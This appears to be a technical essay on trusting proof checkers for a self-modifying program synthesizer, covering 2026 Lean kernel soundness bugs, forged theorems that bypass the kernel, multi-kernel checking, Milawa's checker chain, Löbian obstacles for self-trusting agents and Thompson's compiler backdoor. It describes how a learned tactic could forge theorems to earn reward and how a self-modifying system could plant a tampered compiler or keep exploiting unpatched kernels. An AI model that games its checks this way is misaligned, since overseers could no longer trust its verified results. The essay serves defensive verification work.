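The bug was a missing type check on definitions that nest one type inside another. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees, so the type being defined, Tree, appears inside List. To derive the induction rule for trees, the kernel copies the definition of List, with Tree as the element type, and checks the copy.

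That works if everything filled in appears somewhere in the copy. But some types have a phantom parameter, which doesn't appear in their contents. For example, a box type might hold one item and have a label that is part of the type but isn't stored in the box. When the kernel copied the definition of such a box, the label dropped out, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could use an ill-typed expression as the label, and the kernel would still accept the whole definition. This was enough to derive "False". The fix makes the kernel check these arguments as well.

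Ordinary source files can't trigger the bug because Lean's frontend, which translates them, checks the arguments itself. But a metaprogram can skip the frontend and send a definition straight to the kernel. The postmortem classes the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Of the five premises, premise 2 failed and premise 1 was unaffected.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reaction to the Collatz case, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. The question in its title is fair, because Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones, and deriving their induction rules takes intricate code. HOL Light constructs such types outside its kernel from simpler rules, so a mistake in that code can make a definition fail but can't prove anything false. Lean4Lean's unfinished correctness proofs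 had not yet covered Lean's inductive types.

### The audits that followed

Bug 14576 was the second Lean kernel bug in a week. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found the first with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel accepted certain definitions that contained a free variable, a name that nothing had introduced. Exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel.

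The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, lists twelve kernel changes, and the Lean Language Reference classes five of them as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a possible one. Most of the rest add checks as a precaution. Two of the five fixes, including the one for bug 14576, address bugs that an attacker could exploit even when a separate program rechecked the proof with Lean's kernel. In the other of these two bugs, the kernel failed to recognize that some complicated expressions for a type's level might simplify to the level of propositions.

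Another batch came eleven days later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes three more routes to "False" that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, had reported. Two were in the kernel's own logic.

One of them let data be extracted from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof that an even number exists might use 2, and another might use 4. If a program could extract the number from such a proof, 2 would equal 4. The kernel must therefore refuse these extractions, so before extracting data from a value, it tests whether the value is a proof. When the test got stuck on a crafted input, it returned "no", and the extraction went ahead. The corrected test reports an error if it can't reach an answer. A second copy of the test elsewhere in the kernel needed its own fix.

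The other bug came from how the kernel stored results. The kernel's equality test doesn't call different things equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. It can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so its answer about a and c depended on whether it had already compared a with b and b with c. A definition crafted to exploit this produced an induction rule whose type didn't match how it computed, which made "False" provable. An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits.

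The kernel now stores only the pairs it has actually compared. It also checks the induction rules it generates, which it previously installed unchecked. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that Selsam's three exploits all need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. That includes anyone running a synthesizer that keeps changing the model that writes its proofs.

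### Results that the kernel never checked

All of those bugs involve a proof that reached the kernel, but a metaprogram can also bypass the kernel. Lean runs metaprograms, including tactics, in the same process as the kernel, and they can change the environment, whose contents Lean treats as already checked.

*PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, September 2023) showed that a few lines of code could add a "theorem" stating "False" to Lean's environment with a meaningless proof that the kernel never checked. Later proofs could cite the theorem, and Lean's command for listing axioms reported that they used none.

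Milner's LCF prevented this with a protected data type, so that only the rules of the logic could create a theorem. Lean 3 similarly let programs reach the environment only through a fixed set of functions, but in Lean 4 the environment is ordinary data. Carneiro wrote in the same discussion that he had known about the problem for some time and didn't regard it as a soundness bug, because it avoids the check without affecting the logic. He compared a proof assistant to a compiler and said it should output proofs for a small, separate program to check. He called keeping a large untrusted program and a small trusted one in the same memory "extremely risky".

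The remedy is to replay the results by sending every stored declaration through the kernel again in a fresh process that runs none of the metaprograms. Within a day of Limperg's post, another participant had a prototype that rejected both of the bogus theorems posted by then. Lean's lean4checker tool now does this, but it assumes that the files Lean saved are well formed, so an attacker who can write malformed files may still get past it.

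Replay is important for systems that learn tactics, such as TacMiner. A learned tactic is a metaprogram, so a library can safely admit one without a soundness check only if the tactic can't write results into the environment itself. If training rewards a system whenever Lean reports success, a tactic that forges a theorem earns the same reward as one that proves it. Rewarding only results that pass replay prevents this.

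Rocq's audit command, Print Assumptions, has a related bug. Users can switch off universe checking, and Rocq is supposed to mark any result that depends on this. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a way of combining modules that loses the mark, so a proof of "False" built with the check switched off appears to rest on no assumptions. Rocq's standalone checker, coqchk, rejects the compiled file. The project lists the bug as unfixed and rates the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk.

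### When a program doesn't run as written

Premise 4 depends on the layers under the kernel, such as the compiler, the runtime and the arithmetic library. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in one of these layers while using GPT-5.6 to try a new code review method. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* appeared in September 2026.

The bug was in the function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while native_decide, which relies on compiled code, could prove that it was not. Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines, and the editor showed the usual check marks.

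The kernel worked correctly, and the list of axioms behind the "theorem" included the extra entry from native_decide. Anyone who allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch between definition and compiled code took five days to fix. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the problem.

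Selsam's third exploit reached the kernel itself. Lean uses a 32-bit counter to track the number of references to each object in memory, and frees the object when the count falls to zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a crafted input could create enough references to overflow the counter, causing Lean to free memory that the kernel was still using. An attacker could use this to prove "False". Reading the kernel's source code would not have revealed the error, because it was in the runtime. The lean-zip test had already exposed a different memory fault there in April. Lean now freezes an object whose counter overflows, so the runtime never frees it.

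Two smaller changes in the same release reduce the risk from arithmetic. Lean uses the GMP library for very large numbers, and its official portable Linux releases now include a newer version of GMP, replacing one with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. The kernel also now limits the numbers it computes to 128 MB by default.

These faults also limit what a verified kernel written in Lean, such as con-leche, can promise, because its proofs don't cover the runtime.

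### How the comparator checks an untrusted proof

The comparator is Lean's tool for judging a proof from an untrusted source. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it relies on a sandboxing program called landrun and an export program called lean4export, with Nanoda as an optional extra. For the list synthesizer, a check would go like this:

1. **Challenge.** A person writes a trusted Lean file with the definitions of "ordered" and "permutation" and the theorem that "sort" should satisfy. Placeholders mark the two things that the synthesizer must supply, the program and the proof.
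2. **Solution.** The synthesizer submits a file with the same theorem and its own program and proof. It may use any lemmas it has learned.
3. **Sandboxed build.** The comparator builds the solution inside the sandbox. All the submitted metaprograms run here, where they can't reach the checking tools.
4. **Export.** The comparator writes the finished definitions, statements and proof terms to a file as plain data. The rest of the work happens outside the sandbox, and none of it runs the submitted code.
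5. **Statement matching.** The comparator checks that the theorem in the solution is exactly the one in the challenge, including every definition that the theorem uses, directly or through other definitions.
6. **Axioms.** It rejects the proof if the proof depends on any axiom that the person has not permitted.
7. **Replay.** One or more kernels check the exported proof from the beginning.

The replay catches a forged theorem like Limperg's because the kernel finally receives its proof. The axiom check catches the string-slicing trick if the person has permitted only the standard axioms. If the synthesizer replaced "ordered" with the weaker definition, which requires only that the smallest element come first, the statements would no longer match. The comparator also catches changes to notation, such as a new meaning for ≤.

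Only the replay protects against a bug in the kernel. In its basic mode, the comparator uses only Lean's own kernel, so it did not catch bug 14576. For proofs that may be malicious, the Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter mode in which several independently written kernels must all accept the proof.

### Can several kernels fail on the same proof?

In March 2026, de Moura argued that an exploit would need the same bug in every kernel. In November, the Hindustan Times gave much the same reason for trusting the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, writing that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

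This claim is convincing for accidental errors. If two unrelated kernels each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a million, and their errors are independent, only about one flawed proof in a trillion gets past both.

A deliberate search changes the calculation. Let Bᵢ be the set of bogus proofs that kernel i accepts. Getting past k kernels requires a single proof p with

p ∈ B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ B_k.

The bugs behind B₁ and B₂ can be completely different, as long as one proof can exploit both of them.

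Kumar's Collatz proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda. Nanoda did check the phantom arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that takes a field out of a record names the record's type, and Nanoda didn't verify that name. The proof put an expression that the old Nanoda would accept in a phantom argument, where Lean's kernel never inspected it. Jeremy Chen had already reported Nanoda's bug, and a fix was out a week before anyone reported Lean's.

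Combining the bugs was easier than it sounds, because a missing check leaves part of the proof unconstrained, and an attacker can fill that part with whatever a second checker gets wrong. It would be harder to combine two bugs that each require the same part of a proof to have a particular form.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

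Adding Lean4Lean would not have helped in this case. A different person wrote it in a different language, but its treatment of inductive types is ported from the official kernel's and inherited the bug.

In August, kernels written by different people had the same bug, a failure that de Moura's argument does allow for. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof that extracted data from a proof. The developers believe Lean4Lean doesn't have this bug, so checking with all three kernels would probably have stopped the bogus proof.

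| Failure | Lean's kernel before the fix, replaying the proof | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| A metaprogram writes a forged theorem into the environment | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unchecked phantom argument (July) | Accepts | Week-old version accepted it, updated version rejects |
| Equality results that depend on order (August) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Data extracted from a proof (August) | Accepts | Accepted it too |
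| Overflowing reference counter (August) | Accepts, given enough memory | Not affected |

Nanoda was therefore useful against most of these failures, but how well it protected against them depended on whether it was up to date and on the kind of bug. Independently written kernels share fewer mistakes but can still share some, and ported code copies the mistakes of the original. Writing kernels in different languages helps most with faults in the runtime or the arithmetic library, because a kernel that doesn't use the faulty part isn't affected.

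### Testing the kernels against each other

Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026, before the summer's bugs. By late November the arena had 36 entries, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and x86 assembly. Of these, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, and nine accepted between one and six. Some entries are variants of the same kernel, so the number of independent implementations is well below 36.

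Some of the invalid proofs, such as one that uses a nested type with an unused parameter, appear to match the July and August bugs. The official kernel and Nanoda now reject them all. Developers can thus quickly check a new kernel against the failures of older ones, although the arena can test only for attacks that somebody has submitted.

The arena also has 30 corner cases with no expected answer, on which kernels are allowed to disagree. In one, the type being defined appears inside another type, with parameters that differ from those in its own declaration. The official kernel, which developers tightened in August, rejects the definition, while Nanoda accepts it. Nobody knows of a way to derive "False" from these cases, but they show that the kernels don't implement exactly the same rules. A disagreement between two kernels therefore doesn't always mean that a proof is bad.

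Speed is no longer much of a reason to use just one kernel. The fastest entry, nano-lean, checks all of Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, about 32 times as fast as the official kernel. It also gave the expected answer on every test that has one.

The verified kernels con-leche and con-ron protect against bugs differently from ordinary kernels, which are used together in the hope that their mistakes don't overlap. A soundness proof rules out a whole class of mistakes in a single kernel, including missing checks and wrong tests for propositions, as long as the proof covers the relevant part of the logic. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it also doesn't depend on Lean's runtime.

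An attacker now has to find a single proof that gets past every kernel in use, including the verified ones. Each reported bug shrinks the set of proofs that could do so, but only for people who update. A self-modifying system that keeps the July 2026 versions of both kernels because they are its fixed point would accept the Collatz "disproof" today. Its agents could also keep searching those two kernels for weaknesses long after everyone else had patched them.

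## Replacing the kernel

A system built around a fixed checker sometimes has reason to replace it, because a kernel that never changes keeps its original bugs. A kernel that checks only tiny steps can also be too slow, taking hours over a proof that a more capable one would check in minutes. But trusting the old kernel doesn't automatically justify trusting the new one, so the list synthesizer needs a rule for deciding which replacements to allow.

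### A faster check for "ordered"

Suppose the list synthesizer often has to prove that some long list, such as a table built into a program, is ordered. Its current checker, A, accepts only small steps. A proof that [1, 3, 3] is ordered contains a proof that 1 ≤ 3 and a proof that 3 ≤ 3, and a list of a million numbers needs about a million such proofs. The system proposes a new checker, B, which accepts everything that A accepts and one more kind of step. For a claim of the form "l is ordered", B can run this function as compiled code and accept the claim if the result is true:

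```
is_sorted []            = true
is_sorted [x]           = true
is_sorted (x :: y :: t) = x ≤ y and is_sorted (y :: t)
```

The system may switch to B if A accepts a proof that whatever B accepts has a proof that A would accept. For the new step, the system can prove this by writing a second function, "build", which turns a list into A's long proof that the list is ordered. If the list has fewer than two elements, "build" returns a one-step proof. If the list is x :: y :: t, "build" joins a proof that x ≤ y to its result on y :: t. By induction on the list, whenever is_sorted returns true, "build" produces a proof that A accepts.

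A has to check this induction only once. Nobody has to run "build", because knowing that the long proof exists is enough.

Now suppose the proposed is_sorted compares only the first element with the others. It returns true for [1, 5, 4, 2], but A accepts no proof that this list is ordered. The condition is therefore false, so the system can't prove it if its logic is sound.

### Milawa's chain of checkers

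Jared Davis built a theorem prover, Milawa, around this condition. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) begins with a checker simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary mathematical review. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the kernel, which has 1,700 lines of Lisp, including 800 for the checker, and processes four commands. Three prove theorems and define functions, and the fourth, "switch", replaces the checker.

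The kernel accepts a switch to B only if the user has already proved B's fidelity claim, which is roughly

∀x. B accepts x ⇒ ∃p. A accepts p, and p and x prove the same formula.

A always stands for the original checker here, even after several switches. But whichever checker is current checks the proof of the claim. Trust then passes along the chain like this:

1. A accepts a proof of B's fidelity claim. Since A is sound, the claim is true, and everything B accepts has a proof that A would accept.
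2. The kernel switches to B. The user submits a proof that a third checker, C, is faithful to A. This proof uses B's new kinds of step, so it is shorter than any proof A could check, and B accepts it.
3. By step 1, C's fidelity claim also has a proof that A would accept, so this claim is true as well.
4. The kernel switches to C, and the same argument applies to the next checker.

Someone who trusts A therefore doesn't have to read B or C. *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) describes a chain in which the original checker has about 100 functions and the final theorem prover has about 2,000.

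Milawa has eleven levels, with A as level 1. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules. One of them turns a proof of "P or Q" into a proof of "Q or P", which takes two more lines at level 1 and one at level 2. Later levels add rewriting and case splitting, and at level 11 a whole sequence of proof tactics can count as a single step. Davis needed the intermediate levels because a direct proof that level 11 is faithful would have been far too large for A to check. Even the proof that level 2 is faithful involves 4,188 theorems and is 1.7 GB in size.

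Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by trying to prove the same moderately difficult theorem at each level. They succeeded at every level except the first, where the proof was too large to build even with 25 GB of memory.

| Level | Size of the proof (million Lisp cells) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

The program that found these proofs is not part of the trusted base. Milawa's user interface lets people skip proofs or add any axiom, but this doesn't matter because the kernel checks the finished proof files. A self-modifying synthesizer could fill the same role, proposing both the new checker and the proof of its fidelity.

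The condition protects only soundness. A checker that rejects every proof satisfies the fidelity claim, so the kernel would let a user switch to it.

### What the chain assumes about execution

The fidelity claim is about B's definition in the logic, but the kernel runs B as compiled code, so the compiled code must agree with the definition. When Milawa's kernel accepts a definition, it gives the same definition to the Lisp system, which compiles it immediately. The kernel also doesn't let users redefine its own functions.

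Switching kernels requires more of the Lisp system than running an ordinary kernel does, because the Lisp system has to correctly compile checkers that nobody had written when it was built. Myreen and Davis therefore wrote a new Lisp system, Jitawa, and verified its 8,200 machine instructions in the proof assistant HOL4. They also proved that Milawa's logic yields only true statements and that the kernel's source code follows the logic. These results show that for any input, including any sequence of kernel switches, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports only true theorems.

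A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy that theorem too. To rule this out, Davis and Myreen ran the entire chain of switches on Jitawa. The run finished without an error in five days, about eight times as long as on a fast conventional Lisp system.

The proof still assumes that HOL4, and the computer it ran on, worked properly. It relies on a hand-written model of the processor, on the operating system and on a few hundred lines of unverified code that start Jitawa. The HOL4 definitions also have to capture what it means for a Milawa formula to be true. Candle, whose soundness theorem also reaches machine code, depends on much the same assumptions.

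The verification also tested whether people can vouch for a short checker by reading it. Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people had reviewed it, but the proof exposed two minor bugs, both of which appear in the printed dissertation. One was an omission from a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen don't see how anyone could have used either to prove something false.

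### Why Milawa doesn't require a proof of truth

A system with a consistent logic cannot prove that everything B accepts is true if B is as capable as the system's own checker, even though such a proof may seem the more natural requirement.

Let T be the logic, and let □φ be the statement that A accepts some proof of φ. T can express this because A is a program and a proof is a finite piece of data. Two theorems apply to any T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

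- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, T doesn't prove ¬□False, the statement that it is consistent.
- **Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ ⇒ φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ ⇒ φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence ¬φ contradicts T, and T proves φ.

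Now suppose that the synthesizer demands a proof of truth before it switches to B:

1. T proves, for every φ, that if B accepts a proof of φ, then φ.
2. B accepts everything that A accepts, and T can prove this too, so T proves that □φ implies that B accepts a proof of φ.
3. Together, these give a proof in T of □φ ⇒ φ, for every φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves every φ, including "False".

A system could pass this test only if its logic were inconsistent, so a sound system could not switch even to an exact copy of its own checker.

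The system can still prove that a more limited checker accepts only true claims. For instance, T can prove that l is ordered whenever is_sorted returns true on l. Step 2 of the argument fails here because is_sorted checks only one kind of claim.

Milawa's condition has □φ where the stricter one has φ:

B accepts a proof of φ ⇒ □φ.

If B is a copy of A, this is trivially true. T never has to infer φ from □φ. When B accepts a proof of φ, the kernel adds φ to its list of theorems, which is harmless because φ was already provable in T. The belief that T's theorems are true comes from the people who chose T, who held it before any switch.

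The drawback is that no chain of switches can make the logic stronger. If the synthesizer needs an axiom that T can't prove, a checker that accepts the axiom will fail the fidelity test, and people have to decide whether to adopt the axiom.

The chain also needs T to be slightly more than consistent, because a consistent theory can still prove that a proof exists when none does. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom □False, which means that T is inconsistent. If T is consistent, then T′ is too, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But T′ proves that T has a proof of False, and therefore of every statement, so T′ can prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts any input.

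A stronger fidelity claim removes this problem by naming the function that constructs A's proof:

∀x. B accepts x ⇒ A accepts build(x), and build(x) and x prove the same formula.

If this claim were false for some x, running the three programs on x would refute it in finitely many steps, so a consistent logic couldn't prove it. Milawa's correctness proofs follow the same approach. For each tactic, Davis wrote a function that constructs the full level 1 proof and proved that A accepts the result.

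*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar discipline to programs that change the interpreter running them. Every proposed change must come with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning here that programs that already worked still give the same results. One accepted change makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, evaluate to 24. The system refuses a change that doubles every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The interpreters form a tower, and a program can change the rule for accepting changes at one level only with the approval of the level above. Lean's kernel checks all the proofs and stays outside the tower.

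### The Gödel machine

Milawa can replace its proof checker, but the replacement must still accept only theorems. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes a design that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof checker, if it first proves that the rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with a program for its ordinary tasks and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The search program generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "add the nth axiom" or "apply this inference rule to those two theorems", so it can't add an invalid step.

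The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved a theorem of this form, for some time t₁ that it can still meet:

u(run the rewrite at t₁) > u(keep searching at t₁).

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that satisfies the inequality is globally optimal, meaning that running it is better than waiting for the search program to find another one. The proof is short. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes every later rewrite the search program would find, so a rewrite can't satisfy the inequality if waiting for a better one would be preferable.

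In this theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular search program would otherwise achieve. If the program is so slow that it would never find anything else, even a tiny improvement counts as optimal.

Consistent axioms also don't guarantee that a rewrite is good in practice. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has no food at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30, so it proves that it should change its plans and leave now. If the shops had closed at 8:00 but an axiom said 8:30, the machine would have found the same valid proof and made a wasted trip.

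Schmidhuber accepts the objection that many useful rewrites can't be proved useful, but says that people can't do much about those rewrites either. This reply is not very convincing, because engineers often adopt changes based on tests. For example, nobody proved in advance that retraining SOAR's language model would help it solve more puzzles.

Search time is a more serious problem. Schmidhuber's search method gives each possible proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^34. He calls the method optimal up to a constant factor, but for this program the constant is about 10^34. He hopes the machine will prove that it can speed up its own search, but it has to find that proof with the slow search. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps self-rewriting but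 drops the requirement for a proof.

One objection is that a harmless first rewrite could lead to a destructive second one. Schmidhuber replies that the proof of the first rewrite has to take into account every later rewrite it leads to. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. If the new version will also rewrite itself whenever it proves that doing so is useful, the old version has to show that those rewrites will be good. To do that, it has to infer "the rewrite is useful" from "the new version will have proved that the rewrite is useful" (□φ ⇒ φ).

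Even a faster search program raises this problem. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, so the machine would need another reason to value the speed, such as having more time for its ordinary tasks. The optimality theorem still holds because it covers only the rewrites the machine makes, but the machine may be unable to justify many of the rewrites its designers had in mind.

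### Agents that must trust their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents "tile" if each one is willing to build a successor that follows the same rules. Suppose an agent and its successor each take an action b only after proving in T that b leads to the goal G. The agent knows that its successor will have such a proof for any action the successor chooses. To conclude that G will happen, the agent needs T to prove that such proofs are right, and Löb's theorem rules this out.

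The agent can get around this by using a stronger logic than its successor. Let T₁ be T together with the axiom □φ ⇒ φ for every φ, where □ refers to proofs in T. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can approve only agents with a still weaker logic. An agent that starts k levels above T can approve a chain of only k successors in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid this loss of strength, but said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They left open what rule an agent that reasons with probabilities should use.

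Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call the general problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, for example from the fact that the successor acts only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares think real systems are unlikely to base all their behavior on formal proofs, but they regard proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

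In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one approach in HOL4. Their tool infers φ from "φ is provable in HOL", assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. The assumption lets them build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL. Anything provable is true in the model, and the tool then shows that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because HOL can't prove that the set exists. Assuming an endless hierarchy of such sets extends the method to systems that replace themselves repeatedly. These assumptions are much stronger than any that Milawa's chain needs.

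According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest of the other fixes lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point can prove that its successor will press it, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and although each argument seems good, no agent ever presses the button.

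Paul Christiano's approach, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces, replaces proof with degrees of belief. A system assigns each sentence φ a probability P(φ) and also has beliefs about its own probabilities. For all rational numbers a and b, it satisfies

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system thus has access to its own probabilities to any desired accuracy but never exactly, and this imprecision is enough to avoid the paradoxes. Christiano and his colleagues proved that such probability assignments exist, but if the sentences include ordinary arithmetic, no program can compute one.

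*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle comes from looking for trust inside the agent's logic. Any agent that acts on its own proofs already believes, outside the logic, that the logic is sound. This belief covers proofs from any source, so the agent should accept its successor's proofs as readily as its own. The argument is right about accepting finished proofs, and a kernel treats proofs from an untrusted model the same way. It is less helpful to an agent deciding whether to build a successor, because the agent must then use the belief as a premise to predict what the successor will do. Reasoning with this premise amounts to using a stronger logic than T, and the same question of trust arises for that logic.

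*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed the problem among the obstacles for agents that have to reason about themselves as part of the world. The list synthesizer largely avoids it because a new checker only has to reject everything the old one rejects, while an agent has to predict that its successor's actions will turn out well.

### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Every argument so far about a kernel's source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how badly this can fail in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack adapts easily to a kernel:

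1. The attacker adds code to a compiler that recognizes the kernel's source. When it compiles the kernel, it inserts an extra rule that accepts any proof containing a secret phrase.
2. The attacker adds code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both of these additions.
3. The attacker compiles this modified compiler and then deletes the additions from the source code.

The source code of both the kernel and the compiler is now clean. But whenever the tampered compiler is used to rebuild the compiler from this source, the new compiler contains the additions again, and so does every kernel it compiles. Neither reading the source code nor proving properties of it reveals the problem.

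The inductive argument that a verified compiler D stays correct as it recompiles itself assumes that the first running compiler, c₀, is correct. If c₀ is Thompson's compromised compiler, then c₁ = c₀(D) is compromised too, even though the proof about D is valid. A self-modifying system with even brief write access to its compiler could install such a c₀, and restoring the source files afterward wouldn't remove it.

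David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can detect the attack. Let s be the compiler's source code, and let c be the suspect compiler, which was supposedly built by compiling s with itself. The test needs a second, independent compiler, d:

1. Compile s with d. The result, d(s), will probably have different machine code from c, because d makes different choices. But if both compilers are honest, d(s) and c behave the same way, since both carry out the instructions in s.
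2. Compile s again, this time with d(s), and call the result c′.
3. Compare c′ with c, bit for bit. Honest compilers with the same behavior produce the same output from the same input, so the two files should be identical.

If c contains Thompson's additions, c′ won't, because s doesn't contain them and d wouldn't insert them. The files will then differ. The test requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same result, and that d compiles s correctly. The compiler d may have been tampered with in other ways, but not in a way that would reproduce the same additions. Wheeler applied the test to GCC, a widely used C compiler, in his 2009 dissertation, and the files matched.

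A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but the source could still contain a bug or a visible back door. As with checking a proof in several kernels, the assurance also depends on how independent the two compilers are. A match would provide much less assurance if one self-modifying system had written or edited both.

Another approach is to avoid running an untrusted compiler. Kumar (2016) describes a verified compiler for CakeML and a kernel for higher-order logic designed to run on CakeML. The CakeML team compiled the compiler inside HOL4 by proof steps, which produced a theorem that a specific sequence of bytes is the correct translation of the compiler. There is therefore no earlier compiler that could contain Thompson's additions. HOL4 itself still runs on an ordinary ML system, so a tampered ML system could affect the theorem, but it would have to make HOL4 accept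 a false proof about machine code for a different program.

### How people revise kernels in practice

Most kernels change without any fidelity proof. Davis and Myreen list the usual safeguards, which include programming languages that prevent certain errors, documentation, test suites, code reviews and tools that scan for common mistakes. They consider it reasonable to rely on these, since a prover with a few obscure bugs is probably still much more reliable than a person checking the very long proofs that hardware verification requires.

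Lean's developers mostly worked this way when they fixed the kernel in 2026. After a change, they can run the new kernel on Mathlib and on the arena's invalid proofs, but neither test can show that the kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement. The review for the August 10 release missed two errors in the kernel's logic that were found within eleven days.

How much a fidelity proof would add depends on the change:

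| Change | Is the new kernel faithful to the old one? | Test that people can run |
|---|---|---|
| An extra check that only makes the kernel reject more | Yes, without further proof | Look for valid proofs that now fail |
| Faster code for the same rules | Needs a proof | Run both kernels on the library and compare |
| A new kind of step, such as is_sorted | Needs a proof | Expand some of the new steps into old ones and check those |
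| A new axiom that the old logic can't prove | No | None that would settle whether the axiom is true |

Fidelity to the old kernel A doesn't help if A is unsound. Once A accepts a proof of "False", it accepts a proof of every statement, so every checker is faithful to it, even one that accepts everything. A system that used Lean's July 2026 kernel to approve a successor could therefore have approved a worse one. Repairs to an unsound kernel have to come from outside the chain, either from people or from a different kernel that people have reason to trust.

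After such a repair, the system has to recheck every result the faulty kernel accepted, which is easier if it kept the full proofs. Lean stores them, so a corrected kernel can recheck them. Milawa's high-level proofs are harder to recheck independently. They are short because level 11 does much of the reasoning itself, so a new checker would have to support the same powerful steps or work from level 1 proofs, some of which were too large for Davis and Myreen to build.

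## Accepting changes on test results instead of proofs

The rules for replacing a kernel depend on a statement that the old kernel can check, and many useful changes come without one. Suppose the list synthesizer tries short programs first and proposes to follow its model's ranking instead. The new order is better if it solves more of the tasks that users will bring, but no formula defines those tasks. The new order may also help with one model and hurt with another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. The synthesizer can still run both orders on a set of tasks and keep the one that solves more, but the result is a measurement rather than a proof.

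### Can a checker decide every change?

Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out one kind of checker altogether. Take any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies this to the safety of highly capable AI systems. The argument has four premises:

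1. The system can compute anything that a computer program can.
2. Safety depends on what the system does, not on how its code is written.
3. Some behaviors are safe and some aren't.
4. A verifier must always finish with the right answer, whichever program it examines.

By Rice's theorem, no such verifier exists. Gumbau Mezquita then asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. This is also a question about program behavior, so the theorem applies again. Having a second AI system audit the first doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor capable enough for the job falls under the same four premises.

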